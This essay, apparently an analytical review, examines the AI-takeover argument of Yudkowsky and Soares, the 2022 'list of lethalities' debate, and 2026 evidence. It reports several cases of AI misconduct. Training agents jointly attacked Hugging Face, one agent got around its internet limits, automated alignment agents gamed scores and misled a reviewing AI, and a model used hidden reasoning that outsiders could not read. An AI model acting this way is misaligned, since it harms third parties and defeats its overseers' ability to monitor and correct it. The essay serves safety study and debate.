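Carlsmith's more modest hope was for AIs that refuse to go rogue, whatever their other goals. The results on this are mixed. About 500 of the agents didn't join the attack, and at least one decided that another agent was acting maliciously and refused to take part. Such refusals are some comfort when one AI acts alone, but much less useful when the hundreds that don't refuse can work together. Anthropic found a similar problem in a study where teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than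 single agents did.

The attack also bears on Collier's question about why Sable's copies would keep cooperating. Hundreds of agents cooperated for several days without anyone designing them to do so. But they were all taking the same test, so their interests coincided more than those of Sable's copies might over a takeover that lasts years.

Conclusions about the agents' motives call for caution. The investigators had to infer motives from what the agents did and wrote, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI also limited the investigators to a period ending on 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Most importantly, the agents were in the middle of a test, so their behaviour shows strong steering within a task but can't show whether they had a goal that would have lasted into the next one.

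### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

The book's barn painter is an invented example. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports an experiment that offers some evidence on how far good behaviour extends beyond the training that produced it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and power seeking, and a small open model that showed each one. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it away. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions.

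The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If training raises a model's rate of good behaviour from 40 to 70 percent, the method has closed half the gap to 100 percent. Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, so agents couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring the others.

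The researchers then tried the best methods on tests the agents didn't know about. All ten methods beat the untrained model. In almost every case, the improvement also appeared in conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

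That last result suggests an answer to the barn example. Many motives would produce good results on a single task, but several very different tasks rule some of them out. This supports MacAskill's point that developers, unlike evolution, can aim at a target. It also shows why aiming is hard, since the researchers needed varied tests to get a result that lasted.

The experiment measured only behaviour, so a model that behaved well for a strange reason would have scored just as highly. The models were also small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and probably had little ability to recognise a test and behave differently during one. They got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. This side effect would be a drawback for anyone who, like Carlsmith, is relying on AIs to follow instructions.

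The agents doing the training were supposed to make other models more trustworthy, but they sometimes cheated. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans, apparently also to get a higher score.

Anthropic has also studied why its own models were involved in cybersecurity incidents. It couldn't find a single root cause, but what it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one production model to the next, and it has some evidence that better training was responsible. This supports critics who say that developers can correct bad tendencies. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which supports the book's claim that some problems are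 hard to notice.

Recent AIs mostly seem to have goals that people can recognise, and training can change how they behave. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both findings. They worry about what an AI would do after reflecting on its preferences, or once it could take over, and none of these systems was in either position.

### AI working on AI safety

Shlegeris expects the world to have changed before anyone builds ASI, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect those changes to make too little difference. The relevant evidence from 2026 is about how much AI can contribute to safety research and how people respond when something goes wrong.

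Chen and colleagues compared their agents with human experts. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the ten kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten kinds. In all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent.

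The contest favoured the agents, because they could test and improve their methods while the human researchers had to submit ideas without trying them. The winning automated method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and emphasise instead the quantity of promising ideas that agents can supply. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while each human researcher was paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

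They also ran a small version of the plan Greenblatt describes, in which each AI helps to align a slightly better one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. Opus 4.8 scores 2 points higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. In around 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72 percent.

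This gives some support to Greenblatt's view, but the comparison favours Sonnet's method because Sonnet was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced both scores. The early model had also already received some training in good behaviour. Chen and colleagues don't know whether such improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

A deeper limitation is that Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure, so they could judge each fix by its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can tell which proposed solutions to the hardest problems are right, and this experiment avoided that difficulty by design. In another project, Anthropic came closer to it by having agents look for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

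Keeping pace with capability research may be the harder part for safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of how safety research can keep up when AI is already helping to build its successors, and Chen and colleagues worry that it might not. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training, whereas some failures may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so it could pull ahead, as one of the book's defenders also predicted.

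In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game, and ARC Prize could read them. Astra did much better in the set-up that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize couldn't see that reasoning, though OpenAI may be able to. If hidden reasoning works better than notes that outsiders can read, companies have a commercial reason to use it, and outside researchers will have less to examine.

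### How people responded to the warnings

According to Fortune, OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company traced it to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Kraus had found it hard to believe that people in the Sable story would keep blaming human hackers for an AI's attacks. In this case, the agents' role became known within days, though they made little effort to hide their identity.

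OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI started to release Astra a week after its delayed run began, and in *GPT-6 Astra* it calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

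On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

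These pauses are evidence against the bleakest view of how companies behave. The company in the story of Sable never notices that anything is wrong, whereas OpenAI did notice and gave up time and probably money to deal with the problem. Its second response was also broader than its first, which is what Shlegeris would hope for if companies learn from experience.

However, the delays were short. Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, so two weeks of progress is about half a point. OpenAI had also strengthened its controls before the September incident, so the earlier lessons weren't enough to prevent it. And Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors.

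Only governments could make everyone stop, and the US president has refused to try. CBS News reported that Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press quoted his promise never to "stifle" AI. He and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

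People who oppose AI for other reasons have had some effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. They think politics could halt a self-sustaining acceleration even if the technology allowed one. People can evidently obstruct AI when it affects their neighbourhoods, but they may not do so because of a danger they can't see.

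The events of 2026 therefore support one part of Shlegeris's expectation. The world has begun to change before ASI, and developers now have experience of AIs that cause real harm without being told to. His other claim, that such changes substantially reduce the risk, is still open. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to do damage but not to avoid discovery, so OpenAI could investigate and try again. If an AI instead waited until it could win, there would be no earlier incident of this kind to learn from.

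## Whether the book made clear what the earlier long lists rest on

Near the top of his June 2022 post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky warned that people will not be able to learn from the failure that matters most. The post gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. The book reaches the same conclusion from a handful of premises. If those premises are what the 43 reasons have in common, the book's shorter argument should make that easy to see.

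### The list of lethalities

Yudkowsky wrote a list because he had failed to write anything better organised. Readers came to him with different ideas about why people would survive AGI, and some were upset when he didn't deal with their idea first. After several attempts he gave up and published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Most of the items are therefore replies to somebody's hope. He arranged them in six groups:

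- **Items 1–9:** The problem is deadly, and solving an easier version of it would not help.
- **Items 10–15:** Whatever developers teach an AI in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones.
- **Items 16–24:** Training does not reliably put a chosen goal into an AI.
- **Items 25–33:** Nobody can read an AI's thoughts or check its plans well enough.
- **Items 34–36:** Schemes such as playing AIs off against each other, or locking one up, will not work.
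- **Items 37–43:** The people working on AI safety are not solving any of this.

Yudkowsky makes three points before the list. In the first, he assumes that his readers know and accept orthogonality, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and resources. He tells anyone who doubts these ideas to find a different introduction.

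Next, he says he isn't asking for perfect alignment. He would accept an AGI that did some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Finally, he denies that alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. As an example of what the textbook might contain, he points to neural networks, which researchers built for decades with a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid. They then switched to a much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked far better. Without the textbook, in his view, people will face a superintelligence with methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

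Yudkowsky comes close to naming a shared basis for the list in item 3, where he writes that practically all of the real danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. This is the idea behind the book's one-shot claim. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would learn within a hundred years which of their ideas worked. Item 4 adds a time limit, because he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first one gaining that ability.

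In 2022, a reader looking for the claim the list rests on could have picked item 3, but could also have picked item 10 or item 21. In item 10, Yudkowsky says that "a huge amount of lethality" comes from having to carry alignment over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. In item 21, he uses "the central result" for the claim behind the sharp left turn, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He doesn't explain how the three items are related.

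### Shorter versions before the book

MIRI started condensing the list within a year. The writer of its 2023 statement had been citing *AGI Ruin* but found it rather long and too focused on particular technical problems. MIRI published ten "basics" instead, then reduced their core to something that "fits into a tweet".

The tweet has three parts. AI will probably become vastly better than people at science and engineering, which will give it a decisive advantage. People are not on track to learn how to aim such an AI at the goals they intend. And an AI with unintended goals will tend to want control of all resources.

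The first of the ten basics is a fast takeoff. The writer expects an AI that can do science to far outperform people immediately or very quickly. The tweet doesn't mention speed, so MIRI had already stated its case without a fast takeoff more than two years before the book came out.

The writer also says that learning AGI was 200 years away would be reason for outright optimism. That makes sense if the main problem is that people won't have done enough work in time, but a superintelligence built in 2223 could be just as alien and just as able to win a war.

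A month later, the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument to be set out as premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) does roughly that, but warns that the real case "isn't a crisp deductive argument". According to the paper, people came to expect disaster because many separate pieces of evidence made it seem more likely, and different pieces mattered most to different people. If so, nearly everyone may give a different answer when asked which premise carries the argument.

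### What the replies of 2022 found

Paul Christiano answered the list in the same month. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) has 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, most without supporting arguments.

Christiano's agreements cover much of the book's case. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He sees very little hope for human control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs are already running somewhere. He also accepts that training an AI to earn a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that an AI with almost any motive might behave well during training to protect its influence.

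His first disagreement is about item 3. He agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments before it. He expects researchers to learn a lot from small models that fail in similar ways. He thinks the trouble is that nothing will force companies to solve the problem before they go ahead. He concludes that the lack of a second try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates fit this distinction because they depend heavily on how well a company uses its safety budget.

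Several other disagreements follow from Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. He expects developers to keep training AIs as their intelligence slowly increases, so developers won't have to rely on one big transfer from weak systems to strong ones. He also expects that before an AI can build nanotechnology, another will have done something slightly less impressive. And he thinks that by the time AIs can double the speed of AI research, they should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too.

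The two men also disagree about how to count the problems. In item 13, Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He guesses that this problem comes about halfway through the alignment problems, in the order they naturally appear. About half of the problems would then appear only after AIs had begun to deceive people, when developers could learn little from good behaviour.

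Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, and if they succeed, they can study those problems in the open. So the possibility that deception hides 20 other problems shouldn't make the overall chance of success much lower. He may be too hopeful about how soon researchers can study deception realistically, but his reply shows that a long list can make one obstacle look like many.

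Christiano also doubts that these particular items are special. A report by his research group, ARC, describes at least ten difficulties that he considers as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and only about half of the ten overlap with it. When a commenter couldn't find a bulleted list of them in the report, Christiano explained that the report was about one central problem and presented the difficulties as objections to possible solutions, so the apparent number of problems depends partly on how the writer organises them.

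In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's arguments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) lists nine items with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team. The eight spoke for themselves rather than for DeepMind.

Some of their comments raise points that reviewers of the book later made. One respondent agreed with item 2, which claims that an AI with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers could easily overpower humanity, but noted that the claim depended heavily on those two words. Collier made much the same objection to Harms's definition of "it". Another respondent wrote of item 15, about fast gains in capability, that fast need not mean discontinuous. A third mostly rejected item 12, about the shift from low to high intelligence, because it relied on a sharp left turn.

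The team also listed the questions behind its most divisive items. One was whether capabilities will increase smoothly, which Collier also asks. Another was whether AI will become useful for alignment before it becomes good at deception, which matters a great deal for Greenblatt's plan.

The survey collected only one score per argument, which its organisers acknowledged was a flaw because people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the danger. On item 16, for example, one respondent strongly agreed that an AI won't automatically have the right inner goals, but thought Yudkowsky's stronger claim was more false than true. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is no particularly compelling argument that AIs will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He said the suggestive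 arguments still justify a lot of work to prevent it.

The search for a common root continued after the survey. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) treats the whole debate as a disagreement along one axis, with Christiano and Yudkowsky representing opposite directions. The axis has no agreed name, so the reviewer calls the camps "Prosers" and "Poets". The reviewer also describes a mixed case, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research alone, then jumps to superintelligence unless interrupted. The key question in that case is how hard it is to stop once AI can do research alone.

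### Ten items, sorted by what they need

The removal test also works on the list. For each of ten items, the table gives the premise that the item most needs to support the conclusion that everyone dies. Neither Yudkowsky nor the reviewers sorted the items this way, and another reader might sort some of them differently. "Dropped" means that an item has no clear counterpart in Wildeford's summary or in what reviewers report about the book.

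| Item | Claim | Premise it needs | DeepMind team, 2022 | In the book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI will not stop at human level | None of the four | Agreed | Kept, with chess and Go as examples |
| 2 | A smart enough AI could overpower humanity | Ability to take over | Agreed | Kept, but Sable uses a virus instead of nanotechnology |
| 3 | Alignment has to work on the first critical try | Insufficient earlier work | Not singled out | Kept, as the one-shot claim |
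| 4 | People can't just decide not to build AGI | None of the four | Divided | Turned into a call for a worldwide halt |
| 6 | Somebody has to use an aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one | None of the four | Disagreed | Dropped in favour of a treaty |
| 13 | Many problems will not appear while AI is still safe | Insufficient earlier work | Divided | Merged into the one-shot claim |
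| 15 | Fast gains will break many safeguards at once | A jump | Divided | Mostly dropped, apart from the story of Sable |
| 16 | Training an AI towards a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal | Alien drives | Agreed | Kept, with evolution as the main example |
| 23 | Accepting correction goes against an AI's other goals | Insufficient earlier work | Agreed | Partly kept, with MIRI's failed attempts left to the supplement |
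| 35 | Rival AIs would act together, so people can't play them off against each other | Ability to take over | Divided | Mostly left to the supplement |

Only item 15 clearly needs a jump, though items 12 and 21, which are not in the table, probably do too. Most of the list would hold without one. Even item 3 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky gives five examples there of an AI dangerous enough to make a try critical, and in three of them the AI neither improves itself nor builds a smarter one. Harms's result for Wildeford's eight steps therefore also holds for the long list.

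The biggest change concerns items 4 and 6. In 2022, Yudkowsky thought an agreement among powerful countries and companies would only delay disaster, unless progress in both computer hardware and software halted worldwide. He looked instead for a "pivotal act", something drastic that the first aligned AGI could do to stop anyone else from building a deadly one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said he didn't advocate it. In the book, he and Soares ask governments for that worldwide halt.

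This change made items 7, 9, 11 and 30 unnecessary. Each argues that a pivotal act would take a dangerously powerful AI, or that nobody could rehearse or check such an act, so they concern a plan for saving the world and not whether a superintelligence would end it. Respondents at DeepMind objected to the idea of a pivotal act in their comments on items 9, 11 and 30. None of the book's main reviewers mentions the assumption these items share, perhaps because the book no longer makes it.

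Most of the remaining items support the premise that whatever happens before ASI will not change the outcome, which Shlegeris finds almost undefended in the book. Items 10 to 36 are mainly reasons why particular kinds of safety work will fail, such as training on safe examples, collecting human feedback, reading an AI's thoughts or confining it. Several of the last seven items add that the field isn't making progress.

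The book has the opposite emphasis. Chapters 3 to 5 are about what an AI will want and why that would be fatal. Yudkowsky assumed much of this in 2022, when he told readers to learn about orthogonality and instrumental convergence elsewhere. Chapters 10 and 11 cover the failure of safety work, to which he had once given around 30 items. This emphasis was sensible for a general audience, but it left experienced critics with little to read on the point they most dispute.

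Yudkowsky and Soares also play down an older premise, the fragility of value, which says that an AI with almost all human values could still ruin the future if it lacked one of them. In a remark that Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky says current technology is too poor to produce an AI that close to human values. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but lead to very different outcomes outside it.

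### The premises reviewers named

The reviewers of 2025 had the short version in front of them, and they still chose different premises.

| Reviewer | Premise named | Does the reviewer accept it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collier | A radical discontinuity before the first AGI | No |
| Alexander | A sudden jump, in the story of Sable | Doubts it |
| Changing Lanes | Training for success makes an AI want things | No, though less firmly by 2026 |
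| The Effective Altruism Forum critic | Training gives an AI the wrong goals | Not persuaded |
| Shlegeris | Changes before ASI will not alter the outcome | No |
| MacAskill | Nothing short of a global halt will help much | No |
| Kraus | Several, including an AI's ability to defeat humanity | Thinks them unproven |
| Transformer | An AI with different goals would exterminate people | Not persuaded |
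| Harms | Safety work will fall short, with or without FOOM | Thinks it likely |
| Kendiukhov | No single one | Accepts the book's title |

Almost everyone who picked out a premise also doubts it, since critics look for the weakest step. The table therefore mostly records disputed premises and leaves out others that the argument also needs but that these reviewers had little reason to dispute.

The table does show one cluster of similar premises. Shlegeris and MacAskill name nearly the same one, though Shlegeris asks what will change before ASI and MacAskill asks what people can do in the meantime. Harms defends that premise. Collier's revised objection is close to it, because she needs the discontinuity to explain why lessons from earlier AIs would not help.

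### How independent are these judgments?

The agreement is less impressive because the reviewers did not all reach it separately. Clara Collier credits Shlegeris's review with helping her explain that AI will have changed the world before anyone builds ASI, so the two of them amount to one source on that point.

Harms also relied on someone else's summary, using Wildeford's to test whether the argument needs FOOM. That summary has no separate step for the AI winning a fight with humanity, so his test could hardly show that the argument depends on the AI winning.

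Many of these people had also been arguing with one another for years. Harms works at MIRI, Shlegeris once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, and Alexander has debated them. Yudkowsky and Christiano were already discussing sudden jumps in 2021. When the DeepMind team rated item 3 in 2022, two members mostly agreed with it but called it misleading, and both referred to Christiano's first disagreement.

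Some evidence points the other way. One commenter under Christiano's post had privately written down disagreements with the list when it came out, then compared them with Christiano's and found 11 points in common, including the complaints about the first critical try and fast takeoff. Another commenter said they would have agreed with almost all of Christiano's claims without knowing who had made them.

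Yudkowsky asked the first commenter why the list had been private, and whether people had been afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. If they had been, the debate looked more one-sided before June 2022 than it was, and Christiano's influence looked greater afterwards.

Whether critics influenced one another matters more for some judgments than for others. Any reader can check Shlegeris's claim that the book needs a further premise, so it makes no difference whether critics reached it independently. The belief that safety work has a good chance of succeeding is more of an estimate. Several critics hold it, but they have learned from one another and some may be repeating another's guess, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

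### Did the short version help?

Harms's review is the best evidence that the book made clear what the earlier long lists rest on. He was already familiar with the subject, yet he writes that seeing that the core arguments don't need FOOM was one of the most useful things he got from the book. He also thinks the book is short and straightforward because Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on the parts of their worldview that their thesis doesn't need.

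Shlegeris's experience supports the same conclusion. He once understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be arguing something else, and he can now state the step he rejects in one sentence: the differences between today's world and the later one will not matter. A disagreement with 43 items would have been harder to summarize. However, he had to write that sentence himself, because he found almost nothing about the step in the book.

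What Harms learned was not new either. Three of the five examples in item 3 already didn't involve self-improvement, and MIRI's tweet didn't mention speed. Soares had written in 2022 that the sharp left turn didn't require an AI to improve itself. The book seems to have made the point easier to notice, which is an achievement for a popular book, but a careful reader could have found it earlier.

Collier thinks the book made things worse, calling it "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing. She advises anyone who wants to understand Yudkowsky's fears to read his old blog posts, mostly from 2005 to 2008. The sudden shift in values that she finds in those posts would at least explain why work on earlier AIs would not help. By 2022, only one item on a list of 43 was devoted to fast gains in capability, and the book hardly explains the idea.

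Harms thinks Yudkowsky and Soares left out something they didn't need, while Collier thinks they left out the reason for their confidence. Both can be right, because the danger doesn't require a jump, but without one, something else has to explain why ten years of experience with weaker AIs would help so little. Dozens of other items on the list explained that. Harms himself relies on the list to defend the book's premise when he imagines Yudkowsky telling someone who expects gradual progress that civilisation is too inadequate to address "everything on the list of lethalities".

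Christiano's reply is also evidence against giving the book much credit. Within weeks of the list's publication, he had separated the need to succeed on the first critical try from the inability to learn beforehand, and the DeepMind team had written out its cruxes by August. People who followed that debate already knew where the main disagreement lay, so their finding it again in 2025 is weak evidence of how clearly the book presents it.

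Reviewers who seem to have had no part in those arguments are a better test, and they focused on different premises. The Changing Lanes reviewer doubted the claim that training produces wanting, and the Effective Altruism Forum critic doubted that an AI would want the wrong things. Kraus came closest to Christiano's distinction when he asked why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first deadly one, but he had to guess at the authors' reason. Three readers are too few to prove much, and each may have named the first step that seemed doubtful. Still, if the book had made it obvious how much depends on earlier work falling short, more of them would probably have discussed it.

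The story of Sable may be partly to blame. In 2021, Yudkowsky complained to Christiano that whenever he sketched a concrete scenario, people took it for the "lynchpin" of his worldview and thought the smallest change to it would refute him. He had meant it only as one example of what could happen. Four years later, he and Soares gave three chapters to a single scenario. Alexander and Collier both centred their objections to it on parallel scaling, and Harms had to explain once again that the argument would work without it.
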